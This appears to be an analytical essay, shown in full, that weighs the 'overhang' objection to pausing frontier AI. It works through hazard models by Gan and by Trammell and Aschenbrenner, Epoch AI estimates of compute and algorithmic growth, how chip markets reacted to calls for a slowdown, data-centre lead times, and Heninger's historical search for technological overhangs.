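The step hazard is the same with and without the pause, since the lab takes the same steps, so it drops out. Two changes in state hazard remain. While the lab waits, the world is exposed to the model it already has. After it restarts, it passes through each later level more quickly, so the world spends less time exposed to each of those models. The change in cumulative hazard is

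ΔH = (length of pause) × h(held model) − (state hazard avoided afterwards)

For a 12-month pause at the start, the first term is 0.0282, because the first model is relatively safe, with a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month. The second term is 0.201. Cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls by about 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 70.3 percent.

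Which of the two terms is larger depends on when the pause begins. The hazard avoided after the pause changes fairly little with the start date, but the hazard of waiting grows quickly, because a later pause means living for a year with a more dangerous model. Gan finds that the two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and that any later pause raises the risk. The other rows below apply the same formula to the same scenario.

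| Start of a 12-month pause | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | none | none | 75% |
| Month 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 70.3% |
| Month 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70.1% |
| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |

The first four premises of the overhang objection all hold in this model, and after a pause the lab catches up at up to twice its former pace. This catch-up is why a pause in the first year lowers the total risk. If compute had stood still during the pause at month 0, there would have been no catch-up, and the total risk would have risen slightly, to about 75.7 percent.

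This also requires the later models to be much more dangerous than the early ones. In the scenario, state hazard is roughly 250 times as high at the end of the climb as at the start, so saving a few weeks near the end reduces risk more than waiting a year at the start increases it. If state hazard were the same at every level, the pause would increase risk by adding 5.2 months of exposure.

### What the numbers rest on

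Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose other values, such as the even split between state and step hazard, for illustration. He describes the magnitudes as judgments, not estimates. Most people would put the baseline risk lower, and the surveys of AI researchers he cites give medians of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophic outcomes. The choice of baseline matters less than one might expect, because the pause cuts cumulative hazard by about an eighth whatever the baseline. A baseline of 10 percent would fall to about 8.8 percent.

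The split between the two hazards matters more. The same pause would lower the probability to about 65 percent if all the danger came from the state of the technology, but would change nothing if it all came from steps.

The model also leaves out much of what people mean by overhang, because only compute accumulates in it. Capability and φ stay fixed while the lab waits, so the lab has no better methods to pick up when it restarts. If outside researchers kept improving algorithms, the lab would catch up faster than the table suggests, which would lower the risk further under the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. In the model, compute grows at the same rate with or without a pause, although a real pause might reduce demand for chips and leave less compute to catch up with. The model has no rival lab (Gan treats agreements between countries in a separate paper), and, like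 the 75 percent figure, it counts danger only up to the end of the climb.

In the example, the pause gives safety researchers 12 more months with the first model but about 6.8 fewer months with improving ones. This leaves them worse off only if a month with improving models is worth more than about 1.8 months with an unchanging one. Every level of capability still arrives 5 to 12 months later than it would have without the pause, so if safety knowledge grew at a steady rate, researchers would know more at each level. Belrose would dispute the steady rate, and the calculation with zero safety productivity can't show whether it holds.

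A model of this kind can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Gan's calculation shows that labs catching up quickly after a pause doesn't by itself mean the pause made things worse. It can't show that fast progress is harmless, because it assumes that each step carries the same risk at any speed. Objectors who think a hurried training run is more dangerous than an unhurried one dispute that assumption, and so far the mathematics has given no reason to prefer either view.

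### When danger rises faster than speed

Gan acknowledges this. He notes that if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, a faster catch-up could add risk, and he identifies this as the overhang worry. The simplest way to represent it is to let the hazard from progress grow with the square of the speed:

hazard per month = h + k · v²

Dividing by v again gives the hazard per unit of capability:

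h/v + k · v

The first part falls as the lab speeds up, because it spends less time at each level. The second part rises. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives −h/v² + k = 0, so the safest speed is

v = √(h/k)

At that speed the two parts are equal. Below it, going faster lowers the total risk. Above it, going faster raises the total.

If h is 0.02 a month and k is 0.005, both invented numbers, the safest speed is √(0.02/0.005), or 2 levels a month.

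| Speed (levels a month) | From time (h/v) | From progress (k·v) | Hazard per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

A lab that restarts at twice its normal pace reduces the risk per level if that pace was 1 level a month, but raises it by a quarter if the pace was already 2. Whether catch-up is dangerous therefore depends on how close the lab's normal pace was to the safest speed, as well as on how much the lab speeds up after the pause.

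Gan's scenario can be recalculated with the hazard from progress growing with the square of speed, keeping the 75 percent baseline and the even split between the two kinds of hazard at full speed. The even split means that full speed is already the safest speed at every level. A 12-month pause at the start reduces state hazard by 0.17, but the faster climb afterward adds about 0.29 of hazard from progress. The probability of catastrophe therefore rises to about 77.7 percent, compared with 70.3 percent in the proportional version. The two effects cancel when the hazard from progress grows with roughly the 1.6th power of speed, so growth modestly faster than proportional wouldn't support the objection in this scenario, but growth with the square would.

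Nobody has measured this exponent, but there are reasons to expect it to be above 1. A lab that trains its next model before it has finished testing the last one may miss warning signs, and regulators who need six months to respond to a discovery can do less when a new generation of models arrives every three months. However, part of the danger may not depend on speed at all. For instance, a particular training method might produce a deceptive model whenever somebody first uses it at sufficient scale.

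In the squared version, danger rises steeply with speed, so anyone who uses it to argue against pausing must also accept that ordinary racing is dangerous and that a lab above the safest speed would reduce the risk by slowing down, as long as it didn't rush later. Uneven progress also adds more hazard than steady progress. Covering 24 levels at a steady 1 a month for 24 months adds 24k of hazard from progress, while waiting 12 months and then covering them at 2 a month adds 48k. This is the clearest mathematical form of the overhang objection, and it applies to the rush after a pause. A lab would avoid most of the extra hazard if it ended the pause gradually and returned to its normal pace, or if it put part of its accumulated compute into safety research.

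### Risk from time and risk from progress

The distinction between hazard that accumulates with time and hazard that accumulates with progress has also been applied to technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper that Gan builds on, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster growth makes it more or less likely that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

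They begin with what they call state risk, where the hazard depends only on the level of technology. As in Gan's model, they add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years, so each level counts in proportion to the time spent there. Moving faster through the same levels then lowers the total, unless the total is infinite, in which case catastrophe is certain either way. Stopping for good is the worst choice, because the hazard would stay above zero forever and a catastrophe would eventually happen. They give the example of a world sent back to its 1924 level of technology. The hazard might be lower than today's for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

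Their analysis of temporary changes is directly relevant to a pause, although they don't apply it to one. If a pause holds technology at a lower level for a while and progress then returns to exactly the path it would have followed, total risk changes only by the difference between the hazards at the lower and higher levels during that time. Such a pause lowers state risk as long as weaker AI is less dangerous than stronger AI. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, the world still passes through every later level at the usual pace, and the pause adds months of exposure at the current level. So where the danger comes only from the state of the technology, total risk is lower the more completely labs catch up after a pause, which is the opposite of what the overhang objection implies.

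Their second kind, transition risk, comes from developing new technology. They let the hazard vary with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, each new development carries the same risk however many happen at once, as in Russian roulette, so speeding up doesn't change the total risk. Speeding up lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. The squared hazard from progress in the previous subsection is the case where ζ is 2, and Gan's step hazard corresponds to ζ = 1.

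Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. Richer societies can afford more protection, so the government tightens its policy as technology advances, and faster progress brings that protection forward. Once the government has begun to act, a brief acceleration raises the total risk only if

ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β measures how sharply the hazard falls when society gives up consumption, and γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the formula applies when γ is above 1). If both are 2, the threshold is 3, and even a squared hazard wouldn't make acceleration dangerous.

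Applying that threshold to AI requires further argument, because the threshold assumes a government that makes the best possible choices by its own standards and safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. The paper's example of such a measure is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well whether one risky experiment is under way or ten. Safety equipment, by contrast, has to be bought separately for every laboratory. Some AI safety work, such as a general method for detecting deception in many models, is probably like wastewater monitoring. Testing each new model for dangerous abilities is closer to buying safety equipment, so a rush would strain testing most.

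The paper also studies a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. A pause on frontier AI slows one technology and leaves most others alone. The paper shows how much this matters with an example in which protective measures improve over time regardless of technology. In that case, slow enough technological growth leaves humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely, while faster growth makes catastrophe certain. People who want to pause AI often expect something similar, that laws, institutions and safety methods will keep improving during the pause whether or not AI does.

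A newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), keeps the general conclusion. According to its abstract, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage from the revised text, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), covers the case where hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then raises transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The formula √(h/k) is likewise finite whenever k is positive and above zero whenever h is.

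2PM concludes that pausing merely lengthens exposure to dangers that already exist. That is right about a permanent halt in a world with some state risk. It doesn't follow for a temporary pause, which can lower state risk if labs catch up, or for a pause on a technology that causes much of the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies. They also say that when danger comes only from progress, a complete stop is the safest path, because the world then never reaches the dangerous levels.

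### A model in which pausing software backfires

An older forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, treats better algorithms as a separate stock that could build up, which neither Gan nor Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. It models the capability of the best AI as the sum of three quantities, each on a logarithmic scale: money spent on training, computation per dollar, and software efficiency, meaning the capability a lab gets from each unit of computation. Each quantity has a fixed amount of room to grow, and the post calls the remaining room "overhang".

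In the model, an explosive takeoff begins when capability reaches a fixed threshold, roughly where AI can do more than 90 percent of cognitive work. The author then asks how fast capability would rise at its fastest. Because the threshold is fixed, labs can't reduce the spending, hardware and software overhangs all at once before the takeoff. If they reach the threshold by spending a thousand times more, they need a thousand times less combined improvement in hardware and software to get there, which leaves correspondingly more of that improvement to be made afterwards.

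The type of overhang that remains matters because labs can use some types faster than others. Spending more takes time because it requires building a larger supercomputer, which the author estimates takes 10 to 15 months. AI researchers could improve software much sooner, so a large software overhang at the start of the takeoff makes the takeoff fast. If a pause stopped work on algorithms while spending and chips kept growing, labs would eventually reach the threshold with most of the software improvements still ahead of them, and thousands of AI researchers would then find those improvements quickly. The post concludes that such a pause could make the takeoff faster and more dangerous.

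Larger training runs also leave labs with more hardware for running copies of the finished model. The author assumes that a hundred times more spending allows ten times as many copies. These produce only about three times as much research, because they partly duplicate each other's work. In the author's simulation, if labs use up the room for more spending three times as fast before the takeoff, its peak speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28.

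The author calls these figures much more illustrative than predictive, and growth of 52 orders of magnitude in a year is hard to take literally. The simulations also vary only spending. The author expects a pause on software to have a similar effect, because it too leaves more software improvement for the takeoff, but doesn't simulate one.

The result supports a narrower claim than the title suggests, because it concerns a pause that holds back methods but lets training budgets grow, which few proposals would do. A cap on the size of training runs would do the reverse. By the post's reasoning, labs under such a cap would have used up more of the software overhang by the time they reached the threshold, so the takeoff would be slower. A pause on all capability research would hold back both software and spending, so its effect would depend on which grew more before the takeoff. The post gives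 some support both to the overhang objection against a software-only pause and to a cap on compute.

A commenter on the post disputed its assumption that the room for more spending is fixed. The commenter argued that this room doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, so scaling up quickly now would slow the takeoff more than the model shows. The author, who spent 33 hours on the post, warned that it might be wrong in important ways. The model estimates the speed of the takeoff, not the risk, so it leaves out the benefit of safety research that people could do in the years before a later takeoff. This omission matters especially for the argument about pausing.

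## How much compute and algorithmic progress would pile up

Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that algorithms don't improve while a lab waits. The essays multiply guesses about compute growth and algorithmic progress to get a backlog in the thousands. Measurements narrow the range considerably for chips but much less for algorithms, which make up the larger part of the backlog.

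### The measured rates

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and chips. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers a wider set of notable models and estimates that training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The growth came mainly from larger supercomputers, the biggest of which had more than 100,000 AI chips by 2025.

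These series depend on estimates for individual models, and companies have disclosed little lately. The largest training run in Epoch's public estimates is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Somebody has probably done a larger one since.

Higher spending explains most of the growth in training compute. The cost of a frontier run rises about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before, which together give roughly the observed 5-fold annual growth. During a pause, a lab that can't do bigger runs would have no reason to raise its training budget, but chips may keep getting better.

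Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025, companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, three times as many as a year earlier. To make these estimates, Epoch AI splits chip companies' reported revenue among chip types, partly from comments on earnings calls, and divides by the chips' prices to get the number sold.

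Sales now grow more slowly than that. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a 6-fold surge in 2023, so the stock's growth must slow too. If the stock tripled in 2025, about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year. If sales then rise 2.5-fold a year, companies add 33 million in 2026 and the stock grows 2.7-fold, then a little less in 2027. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

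Chips also take time to start running after a sale. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

Epoch AI estimates that chip price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch calculates it by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, after inflation. Price-performance rose only about 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. It might therefore barely improve or double during a one-year pause, depending on where the pause fell in the product cycle. Epoch uses peak performance from specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach, and counts Google's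 and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made.

Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, infers it from growth in the time horizon. This measure, from the testing organisation METR, is the length, in human working time, of the longest software tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold a year. The paper separately estimates how much the horizon rises with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. By that estimate, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year to produce the trend. Training compute grew roughly 4-fold a year, so the paper attributes the remaining growth, about 3.5-fold a year, to algorithmic progress.

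An earlier study led by Anson Ho, which left out improvements made after the main training run, reached nearly the same number. But the 95 percent interval on the newer estimate runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. Because that estimate is a remainder, it includes the errors in everything subtracted from it, as well as gains from anything other than compute, such as better training data.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
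|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5× | 4× to 6× |
| Installed AI chips, by computing power | 3.3× since 2022, falling towards 2.5× | Estimated from revenue and prices |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36× to 1.66× |
| Algorithms | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |

A figure of this kind applies to the leading models. Labs behind them may cut the cost of matching an existing model much faster than this, partly by training on its answers. Those savings are weak evidence of how far the leaders would jump after a pause, because the leaders would have no stronger model to copy.

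### One, two and five years of accumulation

A cap on training run size would stop growth only in the top row of that table. A halt to all capability research would also stop most of the growth in the bottom row, and limits on chip production would slow growth in the second row.

The next table shows how much more effective compute a lab could put into a training run when a limit ended than when it began. It uses annual growth of 2.5-fold for chips, 3.5-fold for algorithms and 1.49-fold for chip efficiency, and assumes the lab keeps the same share of the world's chips and trains for the same number of months. In the row for chip efficiency alone, the lab's budget for a run stays fixed and only the chips get better. In the quarter-pace row, rules slow the growth of both chips and algorithms to a quarter of its usual pace, measured in doublings. The quarter is an invented figure.

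| What continues during the limit | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Normal progress stored per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except frontier training | 8.8× | 77× | 51,000× | 9 months |
| Chip purchases, but no work on algorithms | 2.5× | 6.3× | 98× | 4 months |
| Chip efficiency only | 1.5× | 2.2× | 7.3× | Under 2 months |
| Chips and algorithms at a quarter of the usual pace | 1.7× | 3.0× | 15× | Just over 2 months |

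The final column compares each row with ordinary progress. Without a limit, training compute and algorithms together would multiply effective compute about 17.5-fold a year, so an 8.8-fold gain equals about nine months of ordinary progress. Even in the case most favourable to the overhang objection, a lab that keeps its old share of the world's chips regains only about three quarters of the lost progress when the limit ends. If only chips get better, a five-year limit stores up about eight months of ordinary progress.

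The missing quarter comes from labs using more of the available chips each year, which amounts to a factor of four after two years. A lab might close that gap by moving chips to training from other work. Whitfill and his co-authors assume, from an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, that training takes only about a tenth of a lab's research compute, so there would be plenty of chips to move. Moving that many would interrupt experiments, and moving more would interrupt service to paying customers. A lab could still do it, so the table doesn't set an upper limit.

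The five-year column is the least reliable because it compares a pause with ordinary progress, which would slow down over that period anyway. Epoch AI points out that the leading labs can outgrow the chip industry only until there are no more chips to take over from others. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and their share grows by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent after five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production, unless spending on chips, already near $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually.

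The size of the backlog would depend mainly on how fast algorithms improve while the largest runs are off limits. If they improve 1.9-fold a year, the bottom of the range, the 77-fold jump after two years shrinks to about 24-fold. At the top of the range, the jump is 8,600-fold. No plausible revision to the chip figures would change the result nearly as much.

### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

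Restricting compute would also slow algorithmic progress if experiments are the bottleneck in finding better algorithms, so much less would pile up. But if the bottleneck is thinking, algorithms would keep improving under almost any restriction on hardware.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker build a model for the case where experiments are the bottleneck. They write a model's time horizon, Y, as some function of effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the gain from algorithms:

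Y = F(A · C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

This is a standard equation from the economics of ideas. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder each new improvement is to find than the last. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Ideas get harder to find, so constant algorithmic progress requires ever more experiments.

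Since training and experiments draw on the same budget, both terms inside F then grow in proportion to the lab's total research compute. If F is also a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, then halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The team checked the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size and training compute but were trained with almost the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. When time horizon was plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line, with about the same slope in both families. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope accounted for 91 percent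 of the variation across 30 data points. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta had trained all its Llama models on the same body of text, which is inefficient for the biggest one, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent.

The estimated slope is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives tasks about 2.8 times as long. The 77-fold jump after a two-year cap in the table above would lengthen the tasks a model can do about sevenfold, for example from one working day to seven. If only chip efficiency improved for two years, the tasks would become about 1.4 times as long. At least on this measure, a jump in compute sounds much more alarming than the resulting gain in ability.

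The researchers acknowledge that the check has limits. It covers two model families and about four orders of magnitude of compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama ones directly but less carefully than METR usually does. If the flattening among the largest models is real, further increases in compute add less and less ability, and slower compute growth delays AI by more. In a version of the forecast that assumes this flattening, AI can do week-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests, compared with two years later in the main version.

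More importantly, the test bears only on the first equation, because comparing models trained with the same algorithms can't show where better algorithms come from. The halving result still rests on the assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. According to the paper, that assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware, so the result should carry little weight for anyone who expects that outcome.

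The researchers partly relax the assumption in an appendix, where algorithmic progress also depends on the number of human researchers. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, in which labour has about two thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute has one third. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The change is small because most of the 45 percent comes from smaller training runs, which matter whatever drives algorithmic progress. The assumption makes a larger difference to algorithmic progress alone, which is the relevant measure for a pause. With these weights, and with OpenAI's staff growing 60 percent a year and its compute about 4-fold, researchers account for around two fifths of algorithmic progress. If experimental compute stopped growing and staff numbers kept rising, algorithmic progress would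 eventually slow to about two fifths of its former pace. Under the compute-only assumption, it would fall towards zero.

Freezing research compute would slow algorithmic progress only a little in the first year of a pause, but a great deal by the fifth. When β is 1, a convenient value close to the borrowed estimates, and experimental compute stays constant, algorithms gain the same absolute amount each year instead of multiplying. Starting from 3.5-fold a year, the total gain would be about 2.3-fold after one year, 3.5-fold after two and 7-fold after five, compared with 3.5-fold, 12-fold and about 525-fold if experimental compute kept growing.

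If final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, the company used nine times as much for experiments, which is evidence that experiments matter. Epoch AI's researchers also expect that less compute for experiments would make new methods harder to find.

The same fact weakens an earlier worry that a cap on training runs would speed up algorithmic research by freeing chips for it. If nine tenths of research compute already goes to experiments, moving the remaining tenth there would increase the compute for experiments by only about 11 percent.

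Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index, and the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason through a problem before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch reports that training compute grew at the same steady rate throughout, so a change of method seems to have more than doubled the pace of improvement without training runs growing any faster. This evidence is weaker than it first looks, because the number of experiments OpenAI needed to find the method isn't public, and reasoning models use extra compute every time they answer.

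AI systems now also supply some of the research labour. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). If agents can stand in for researchers, the labour term could grow far faster than 60 percent a year. Because agents run on chips, a rule that limits all research compute would limit them along with the experiments, but a cap on the size of training runs would not.

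How much algorithmic progress would pile up depends on the rule. Under a narrow cap, experiments, staff and agents would all keep growing, and something like the full 3.5-fold a year would accumulate. If the rule also froze research compute, a few years of algorithmic gains would probably still accumulate, at a steadily falling rate. Algorithmic progress would stop completely, as the table assumes, only if the rule also stopped people from thinking about algorithms, or at least from testing their ideas.

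### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The first row of the accumulation table assumes that chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year even though nobody can train a stronger model. The main reason to expect this is demand from work that a training cap wouldn't restrict, such as serving customers, ranking posts and ads on social networks, and running smaller developers' models. Buyers were short of chips for this work in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the price of renting chips rose about 30 percent that year, as Epoch AI reported in May.

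Some of that demand depends on progress, though. Customers spent more on AI partly because new models could do more, especially in programming. If models were frozen, companies would keep adopting the existing ones for years, but the steepest growth in demand might end sooner. Developers might also become more efficient at serving the models they have. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that continued, a fixed amount of demand would need fewer chips each year.

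In September 2026, the stock market reacted as if a slowdown would reduce chip purchases. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models, and Altman and Musk backed him. On Monday morning, an index of American chip companies fell almost 6 percent and Nvidia fell more than 3 percent, while shares in some of the largest chip buyers, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who predicted that if progress slowed, these buyers would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." Their revenue would keep rising while their spending fell, as happened at Amazon when it stopped building warehouses after the pandemic.

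If Luria is right, the chip part of the overhang objection is much weaker, because a slowdown would also slow the purchases that were supposed to pile up. Others disagreed. Bernstein analysts argued that a slowdown isn't a pause, that demand for chips now comes more from running models than from training them, and that this demand exceeds supply (quoted in Caixin, *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌*, 2026). Bank of America's analysts still expected strong demand for several years (Business Standard, *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers*, 2026). Billy Leung, an investment strategist interviewed before the markets opened, thought the call for slower progress would only stretch the timeline and didn't change the money going into chips (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*, 2026).

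The share prices can't settle the question, because other things could also have moved them. Oil had passed $108 a barrel that day, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5 percent, and investors expected the central bank to raise rates. Chip shares had already fallen 14 percent from their June peak. If investors had expected a slowdown that would halve chip sales, a 6 percent fall would be oddly small. A fall that size fits better with investors thinking a slowdown unlikely, or agreeing with Bernstein that one wouldn't matter much. Luria doubted that the labs were really slowing, because none had announced a moratorium on training.

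Nvidia's later results show no drop in orders. Nvidia announced that its revenue in the quarter ending 25 October doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, with $107.6 billion from data centres. Sales to the largest cloud companies rose 23 percent on the previous quarter. Nvidia also raised its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from $279 billion to $390 billion, mostly through multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Much of the revenue came from orders placed before September, so it is weak evidence of how customers reacted. The commitments are stronger evidence, because they cover later years and Nvidia would lose money on them if demand collapsed. But nobody had imposed a cap on training, so we can only guess how the companies would behave under one.

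A large stock of compute would build up even if companies stopped raising their spending. If buyers spent each year what they spent in 2025, and chips improved 49 percent a year, the world's stock would grow about 3.5-fold in two years and 14-fold in five, before any losses from wear. If sales kept growing at their recent pace, it would grow almost 7-fold in two years and roughly 100-fold in five.

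Wear would substantially reduce the stock of AI chips only if purchases stopped entirely for several years. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI chip lasts four years. Two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, so two years without purchases would retire only about a tenth of it. About a third would be gone after three years, and all of it after four. A long pause without purchases could therefore leave labs with less hardware than they started with, but no forecast of demand supports a complete stop. If customer demand continued, companies would keep replacing old chips with better ones.

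### How quickly labs could use the backlog

Even with a large stock of chips and methods, labs may have to buy more chips, build data centres and train for months after a limit ends before they have a stronger model. A gigawatt data centre, about the size of today's largest, takes a little over two years to build, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. The delay grows with the scale of investment, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis from 2025.

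| What the lab needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

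Each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds roughly a year of waiting. Investors want to see what one scale of investment earns before they fund the next, so longer lead times also delay investment. Epoch's researchers estimated that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster back from about 2030 to 2035. They acknowledged that the effect might be half as large, and noted that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years.

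By 2026 the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared at the biggest labs. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch expected a similar rise in 2026. But OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies that the electric power of its data centres will grow more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from 3-fold.

Construction lead times slow the catch-up after a pause only if building stops during the pause. If companies keep building data centres for their customers, the buildings, power supply and chips will be ready when the pause ends, and labs will only have to move machines from one job to another. If building stops, labs face the full wait, but they also have much less to catch up with. An estimate that combines a huge stock of new chips with years of construction after the pause therefore counts the same construction time twice.

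New hardware also goes into service faster than it used to. Nvidia says its largest customers got its newest systems, Vera Rubin, running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

The time a training run takes sets another limit. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If each delivers 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed, and a run achieves 30 percent of that, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. A run ten times as large would take a little over four months, and one a hundred times as large about three and a half years. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The tenfold run would take about seven weeks there, and the hundredfold run 17 months. If labs have already done undisclosed runs several times the size of Grok 4's,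 runs ten or a hundred times as large as those would take proportionally longer.

A lab with plenty of chips could therefore make up about one order of magnitude of training compute within months of a limit ending, but the next order would take much longer. Spreading a run over several sites could take the lab further. The one-order estimate fits the accumulation table, in which two years of continued chip purchases leave a lab with 6.3 times the hardware. Most of the 77-fold jump comes from better algorithms, which produce a stronger model from a run of the same size and so don't need construction.

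Methods developed under a cap would have been tested only below it, so labs would still need to find out whether they work at full scale. Epoch's researchers note that labs learn how an algorithm behaves as they increase the compute behind it, and that this is a reason to scale up in steps. The first run far above the cap would combine several years of changes that nobody had tested together at that size. A careful lab would do some intermediate runs first, but one in a hurry might skip them.

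Suppose the lab needed six months after a two-year cap to finish the intermediate runs and the first full-sized one. It would make eighteen months' worth of normal progress in those six months, three times its usual pace. If scaling up took eighteen months instead, the lab would advance no faster than before the cap. In Gan's model, which includes no backlog of algorithms, the lab restarts at twice its old speed after a one-year pause.

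## What past cases and recent pauses show

How quickly labs would use a backlog after a pause depends on people and institutions as well as chips. Growth rates provide little information about people and institutions, but the history of other technologies might provide more. Jeffrey Heninger searched that history for AI Impacts in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, and his summary answer was "No."

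### Heninger's search

Heninger looked for technologies that depend heavily on one input, as fast vehicles depend on engines. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to stop its progress while the input kept improving. Progress then had to resume faster than before because of the better input, and return the technology to its old trend.

He used the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and production over time. He also used 21 cases from AI Impacts' own study of sudden jumps in technology, mostly series of performance records. He looked at several hundred graphs in all, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

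The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. It rose steadily between the world wars and stopped in 1939, when industry turned to military production. It rose again in 1947, but significant progress didn't resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but progress stopped again just short of the pre-war trend.

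The war ended in 1945, so this backlog went unused for 18 years. Heninger notes that few people cared much about the record, and that even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He thinks that if the technology had mattered more, someone would have built a jet car earlier and growth would have been smoother. A lab with billions of dollars at stake would not wait 18 years after a pause ended, so the slow start in this case is no reason to expect one in AI.

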